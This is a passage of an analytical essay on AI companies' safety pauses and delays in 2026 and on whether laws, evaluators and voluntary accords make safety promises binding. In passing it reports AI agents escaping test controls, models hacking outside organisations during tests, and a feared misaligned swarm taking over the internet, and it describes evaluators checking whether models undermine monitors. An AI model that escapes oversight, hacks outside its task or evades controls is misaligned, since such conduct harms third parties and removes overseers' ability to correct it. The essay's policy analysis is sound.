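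Anthropic won't lose all of that progress, because its smaller research projects continue. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the company is using the time. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months and is moving more than 100 others. It now requires its most sensitive models to be trained and run on computers with tightly restricted access, and it is reviewing its training environments and data. Anthropic says it will wait longer if the results are not good enough by January.

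Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work once it has judged internal use to be safe. The wait is meant to give people time to study each new model before it is used to build its successor. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long.

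The pause on general releases may be the more costly step. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed some launches because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models, and that it had limited its own staff's use of one model while testing continued. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, its most advanced lines. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* dates the latest of these updates to 9 November, three weeks before the essay.

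### Three explanations

Most of these decisions were choices rather than requirements of the companies' safety policies, so the companies could choose differently in future. The limits on GPT-6 Astra best fit the idea that a policy worked as written, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model that reaches a dangerous level. But OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time, so it is hard to say which rule it was following. Anthropic's policy now requires a delay in only two situations, and Amodei presented the November delay as a voluntary step to meet a "higher standard of safety". Jain attributed the decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra to poor results in alignment tests, and her quoted remarks don't mention a threshold in the framework.

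Incidents explain more of the pauses in the table. Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed an escape, and Anthropic's summer pause followed its discovery that Claude had hacked other organisations. Amodei denied that an incident caused the November delay. But in September he had named the Hugging Face break-in as one of two reasons for slowing down, so a rival's accident seems to have influenced Anthropic too.

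A company faces much less pressure over an incident that stays private. Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, and Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. KTVU lists the case among the year's incidents and mentions no pause after it.

The best explanation for Anthropic's restriction of Mythos and OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is that each company could hold back a model without much harm to its business. Incidents don't explain either decision. Anthropic had a lead when it held back Mythos, and OpenAI had a new flagship when it dropped a flawed successor. Anthropic could also afford its November delay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before its listing. The listing raised another $81 billion.

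This explanation fits OpenAI's September pause least well. Two days after the pause began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz judged gave Anthropic a clear edge among the most capable models. OpenAI was also making heavy losses, and it later said the pause came at a "real competitive cost". A company that always put competition first would have patched the configuration error without pausing.

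But that pause lasted only 11 days. Anthropic delayed its training by at least six weeks when it was ahead and had plenty of money, and it restricted Mythos for four months when it thought it was several months ahead. Three cases, each involving a different act, are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that competition limits how long a company will wait, even when it doesn't prevent a delay entirely.

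The last column of the table shows that each time, the company released another model during the pause or soon afterwards. Frontier developers now sell several lines of models, so they can hold one back and still have something new to offer.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

Companies could wait longer if their rivals waited too, and in 2026 several people in the industry publicly asked for this. In July, employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei used the phrase in September.

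Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. As a result, it has been advancing much faster since about the summer and could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second is that the Hugging Face agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

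He also answers the objection that researchers would have no good use for the extra time. He thinks this was right in 2023, when others first proposed a pause, because researchers could learn little about deception or loss of control from that year's weak models. Today's models do misbehave in ways worth studying, so he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's own six-week delay is small by that standard, at about a ninth of a year.

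In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) in November called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His main reasons were that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the benefits of AI are so large. He asked for a law that would let the authorities block the training or use of models whose safeguards had not kept up.

Altman backed the September essay, saying "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down, even though Meta had delayed one of its own models. President Trump firmly opposed the proposal, and Condon quotes him as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it was ahead of China. The analyst Ben Thompson called the proposal unrealistic, according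 to Tech Trenches.

Others thought Amodei was asking for too little. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's "race to the top", its strategy of leading the field so that others copy its safety practices, also pushes everyone to build superintelligence sooner. That is a bad trade if even Anthropic's practices are inadequate, as he believes. He also says Amodei's essay doesn't explain why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would realise that it couldn't.

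### The charge of self-interest

The harshest critics say Anthropic's caution benefits Anthropic. Tech Trenches makes several arguments for this, some much better than others.

The weakest is about timing. The blog notes that the September essay came ten days before Claude Opus 5.5 and the November essay 11 days after Anthropic listed its shares. It admits that it can't prove anyone planned this. Anthropic has so many launches and financial events that an essay would have trouble avoiding them. Between September and November it released Opus 5.5, published its share prospectus, released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 together, and listed on the stock market. Of the 91 days in those months, 70 fall within 11 days of at least one of these events. Two dates chosen at random would both be that close about 59% of the time:

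(70 / 91)² ≈ 0.59

A better objection is that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay. The company hasn't published the original start date, and it alone will decide when its security is good enough. Based on the months it named, the delay could be about five to thirteen weeks. The one piece of supporting evidence is Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October, which, according to Tech Trenches, already said that the company had recently decided to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic rescheduled something.

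The prospectus also lists protecting Anthropic's weights from theft as one purpose of the delay. Those weights are among the company's most valuable property, and any business would want to guard them, so the delay may not have been purely a sacrifice. It could still help safety, but the commercial motive makes it weaker evidence that Anthropic puts safety before profit.

Critics also have evidence that Anthropic asked for less in private than in public. In October the press obtained a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. After a backlash, Anthropic said it would change that part, and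 Amodei argues in his November essay that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. He may have changed his mind or been embarrassed into this position, but he published it after the leak.

Another complaint is that the rules Amodei wants would be easier for a rich company to bear than for a challenger. That is true of most safety rules, but his proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which already spend enormous sums on training.

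### Whether rivals matched Anthropic

After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic should do the same. It could hold back new models at its Opus and Mythos levels until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released another Astra or Sol or somebody else caught up. This is close to the repeated game between two companies, in which each waits as long as the other does. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol at almost the same time, so the condition for waiting was broken immediately, and both companies had launched stronger models by mid-November.

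In October, Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company would not slow frontier development on its own. The November delay, which gave six weeks to security and alignment work, is a partial exception, but it falls far short of the industry-wide slowdown that Amodei wants.

OpenAI published a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It defends competition because competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, but it also argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises the post in some detail and mentions no delay like Anthropic's. OpenAI had ended its own pause two months earlier.

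In the same post, OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. It decided to publish its progress on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is OpenAI's closest approximation to a model's IQ. Rivals would learn from this how capable OpenAI's models are, but not how careful the company is. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, information about how careful a company is clearly helps.

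## What makes a safety promise bind

OpenAI would know more about its rivals' standards if those rivals could not break or drop their promises unnoticed. A promise binds a company when it passes three tests:

1. Someone outside the company can see a breach.
2. A breach costs the company more than it gains.
3. The company cannot quietly rewrite the promise.

The first two tests are linked. If a company gains G by breaking a promise, and outsiders catch a breach with probability p, the penalty has to be at least

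G / p

to make the breach a bad bet. Suppose that keeping a promise means a delay that costs $200 million, and that outsiders catch half of all breaches. The penalty must then be at least $400 million, whether it comes as a fine or as lost customers. The third test matters because a company that can replace a promise the day before a launch never has to pay.

### California's law on safety frameworks

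Until 2026, an American company that ignored its own safety framework mostly risked its reputation. Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has required large frontier developers to "write, implement, and comply with" a published framework, in the words of an analysis for the Legislature. A developer that doesn't follow its framework can therefore be in violation of state law.

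The company must also publish a report before deploying a new frontier model. A late report like Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro would now be illegal in California unless the company could show that an experimental launch isn't a deployment.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI brings in that much revenue about every 13 minutes. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million late in the process, according to another analysis for the California Legislature. If the state catches half of all breaches, a single $1 million fine deters only those worth less than $500,000 to the company. But fines for several violations would add up, and business customers might care more about a finding that the company broke the law than about the size of the fine.

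SB 53 also lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. On a plain reading of the law, a company could loosen a rule, release a model and explain the change three weeks later. Anthropic's own policy is stricter and requires the company to publish changes no later than the day they take effect.

Outsiders can see less than lawmakers first intended. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030 of whether developers followed their own protocols, but the enacted law does not. Companies send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Late amendments also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. In a September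 2025 analysis, an Assembly committee called the bill a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI treated its new coding model as "High" risk for cybersecurity in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), dated 5 February. At that level, OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 2026).

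OpenAI denied this and said it was "confident in our compliance" with the law. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI's tests and internal advisers found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. But the company conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

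OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI didn't find the wording ambiguous. Launch day is a poor time to settle an ambiguity, because the company has an incentive to choose the interpretation that allows the launch. OpenAI could have published the clarification a month earlier, when no launch depended on it.

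Under a voluntary framework, OpenAI's interpretation of its own text would have settled the argument. Under SB 53, a court makes the final decision, but only if the attorney general brings a case. In February his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling or fine over the release has become public since, so the allegation remains unproven.

### A lawsuit under older laws

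California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53.

The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it left out safeguards and missed signs that agents had escaped. If a court agrees, a company's public statements about safety can bind it without an AI-specific law, because misleading consumers is already illegal. But this liability gives companies a reason to say less, since a company that never described its oversight would be harder to sue for misleading people about it.

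The possible consequences go beyond SB 53's fines. California wants a court order requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Attorney General Rob Bonta blames the break-in on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

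The case also illustrates how hard it is to find out what happens inside a company, even with a subpoena. The state complains that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, and that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory had found. No court has ruled on these claims.

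### Europe, New York and Illinois

The EU AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and order a company to withdraw one. The maximum fine for these providers is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, roughly OpenAI's present rate, the maximum would be $1.2 billion. Even if the Commission caught only half of all breaches, the expected fine at that maximum would be $600 million per breach, which is more than a $200 million gain.

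The Act may not cover the stage at which the July break-in happened. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank CEP, Küsters writes that Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, while Article 55(1)(c), on reporting serious incidents, applies to providers of models already on the market. The model mainly responsible was internal, so he thinks OpenAI had no clear duty to report the break-in to the EU.

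This is one analyst's interpretation, and the Commission could take a different one. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the case for a duty to report would be stronger if that model was already on sale in Europe. The gap matters either way, because companies usually run their most demanding tests before launch. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators also look into accidents on test flights. He suggests that the Commission could close the gap through guidance or the Act's code of practice.

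New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois has turned to audits, which California dropped. An audit can reveal a breach that no published document would, if the auditor doesn't depend on the company's goodwill and reports to someone who can act on the findings.

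### Thirteen companies and their detectors

The best evidence on whether laws get safety tools into use concerns detectors for AI-generated content. Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act and the California AI Transparency Act have required covered companies to offer the public a tool for checking whether their systems made or edited a piece of content.

Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, and the human-rights group WITNESS checked 13 companies that month: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Grok's maker xAI, Midjourney, Mistral, HeyGen, Synthesia, ElevenLabs, Suno and TikTok. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the six companies with a detector, only one had a tool that identified every image its own AI had generated.

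The law does well on the first test because a missing detector is easy to notice. Yet more than half the companies seem to have missed the deadline, a poor result for a duty with a known date. They may have doubted that anyone would enforce the rule promptly. The check doesn't show how many of the six built their detectors because of the law. OpenAI, at least, had other reasons, since it had already offered a public tool for images in May.

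Some of the seven may have a defence. In Europe, only the 82 companies that signed the relevant section of the code of practice had agreed to build a detector, and other companies had until 2 December to make their content detectable in some way. The California law applies immediately to providers with at least a million users, but Indicator had to estimate user numbers from web traffic, so some of the seven may fall below that threshold. A check early in the new year would show which companies were late and which ignored the law.

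Identifying every image is also a demanding standard. Indicator ran 243 tests. If it had divided them equally among the six detectors, each would have faced about 40, and a tool that recognised 95% of its company's images would get all 40 right only about 13% of the time:

0.95^40 ≈ 0.13

Some of the five imperfect tools could still be good. The seven missing tools are much stronger evidence that the law had not yet worked.

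### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators inside a company could see things that a law based on published documents would not cover. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-level access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic was the first to start, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices. METR can publicly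 object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs approval to publish. Accenture could still produce good evaluations, but its financial stake in the partnership gives it a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

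OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four outside organisations:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the company's controls, and whether monitors would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; OpenAI and METR have yet to agree on the scope of a second study |
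| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a longer follow-up planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The assessors have much less access than an employee. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised both limits in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

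Apollo may publish information from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell the public that it refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement. That right is valuable because readers can at least learn where the evaluators could not look.

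A more basic problem, as Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* notes, is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors might discover a dangerous model and still not know whether the company had kept its promises. Zvi quotes three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI, who say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They may have a grievance, but they also worked closely on the METR report about the Hugging Face break-in, so they know how such reviews work.

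Even Anthropic's better arrangement is small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He thinks a team that size would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Still, METR used inside access this autumn to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and no outsider could have measured this as well from published material.

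### The White House accord and the planned standards body

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. They promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

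For two months the accord had few concrete dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists those the White House announced on 3 December, after a meeting with the government's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place, and a board committee will "aim" to meet to review the company's compliance.

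These dates make the accord easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments, because anyone can ask a company in January for the name of its auditor. The auditor's quality will be harder to check, because the company chooses and pays the auditor and the listed milestones don't include publishing the findings. OpenAI already counts its four assessments towards the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, although the assessors agreed to address much narrower questions than an audit of all OpenAI's controls would.

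Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body, reportedly called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. The companies first wanted federal oversight, writes Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. They now plan to go ahead without it and hope to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. There was no sign of a launch by late November.

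FINRA is a promising model, but its most useful features depend on the government. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end a business, and a federal agency supervises FINRA itself. A company could leave a voluntary AI body after an expensive ruling. Leaving would harm only its reputation, unless customers, insurers or governments refused to deal with non-members.

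| Device | State in early December 2026 | Can outsiders see a breach? | Cost of a breach | Can the company rewrite it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January | Partly; internal risk summaries are confidential | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes, with reasons published within 30 days |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August | Partly; tests before launch may fall outside it | Up to 3% of revenue or €15 million | No |
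| Evaluators at Anthropic | METR at work since October | Yes, within METR's access | Reputation | Yes |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | Four pilots announced | Only within narrow subjects | Reputation | Yes, and the first pilots are short |
| White House accord | First deadlines in December and January | Missed dates, but probably not weak audits | Reputation and official displeasure | No rule prevents it |
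| Planned standards body | Not launched | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

### Whether binding rules would help

Supporters of binding rules can point to the last two columns of the table, where every voluntary device is weak. Some members of Congress have proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits. The Trump administration prefers to work with the companies instead of regulating them, as the vice president said at the accord's launch (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

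One objection to binding rules is that companies will game them. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI defended the release with a narrow reading of its own text. A law like SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. Under a purely voluntary framework, companies earn praise for bold promises and risk embarrassment if they miss them. Under SB 53, the state can also sue if they break a firm promise, so a cautious lawyer will replace "we will" with "we may". Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically requires companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

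The law should specify the minimum content of a safety framework, so that a company can't comply by writing an empty one. Companies will look for gaps in the law, just as they already game voluntary promises, but a regulator can close a gap in a rule, while nobody can make a company close one in its own policy. Robinson, who emphasizes culture more than rules, would have a better answer than most lawmakers to a company that follows every rule but ignores its staff's warnings. Those staff can at least cite a rule, and SB 53 lets them sue if the company punishes them for speaking up.

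The other objection is that rules would slow down only the country that adopts them. Trump made this point when he refused to put "brakes" on American AI while the country was ahead of China. The strength of this objection depends on the rule. Publishing a framework or admitting six evaluators takes hardly any time, but a compulsory 90-day wait before a company uses each new model for research could reduce the American lead substantially. If that lead is about eight months, as the gap between Claude Mythos and GLM-5.3 suggests, one wait could use up more than a third of it, and three in a row could use up all of it.

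Supporters of a national law can reasonably reply that the closest competitors in most of the 2026 cases were American companies, and such a law would bind all of them at once. In the two-company game, where shipping early always scores one point more than waiting, an expected fine of more than one point makes waiting the better choice whatever the rival does. OpenAI complained that California singled it out for an industry-wide problem, which is an argument for a rule that covers the whole industry.

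Second, a law can cover any company that offers its products in a market, wherever the company is based. The EU's rules apply to any provider that offers its products there, and California's detector rule applies to any sufficiently popular provider accessible in the state. A Chinese company that wants those customers has to comply. Such laws don't cover models that a foreign company uses only internally, and they work poorly for models whose weights anyone can download.

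Only an agreement between governments could cover those cases, and the latest attempt is also voluntary. Six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies promise to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and it isn't clear how anyone would enforce the call.
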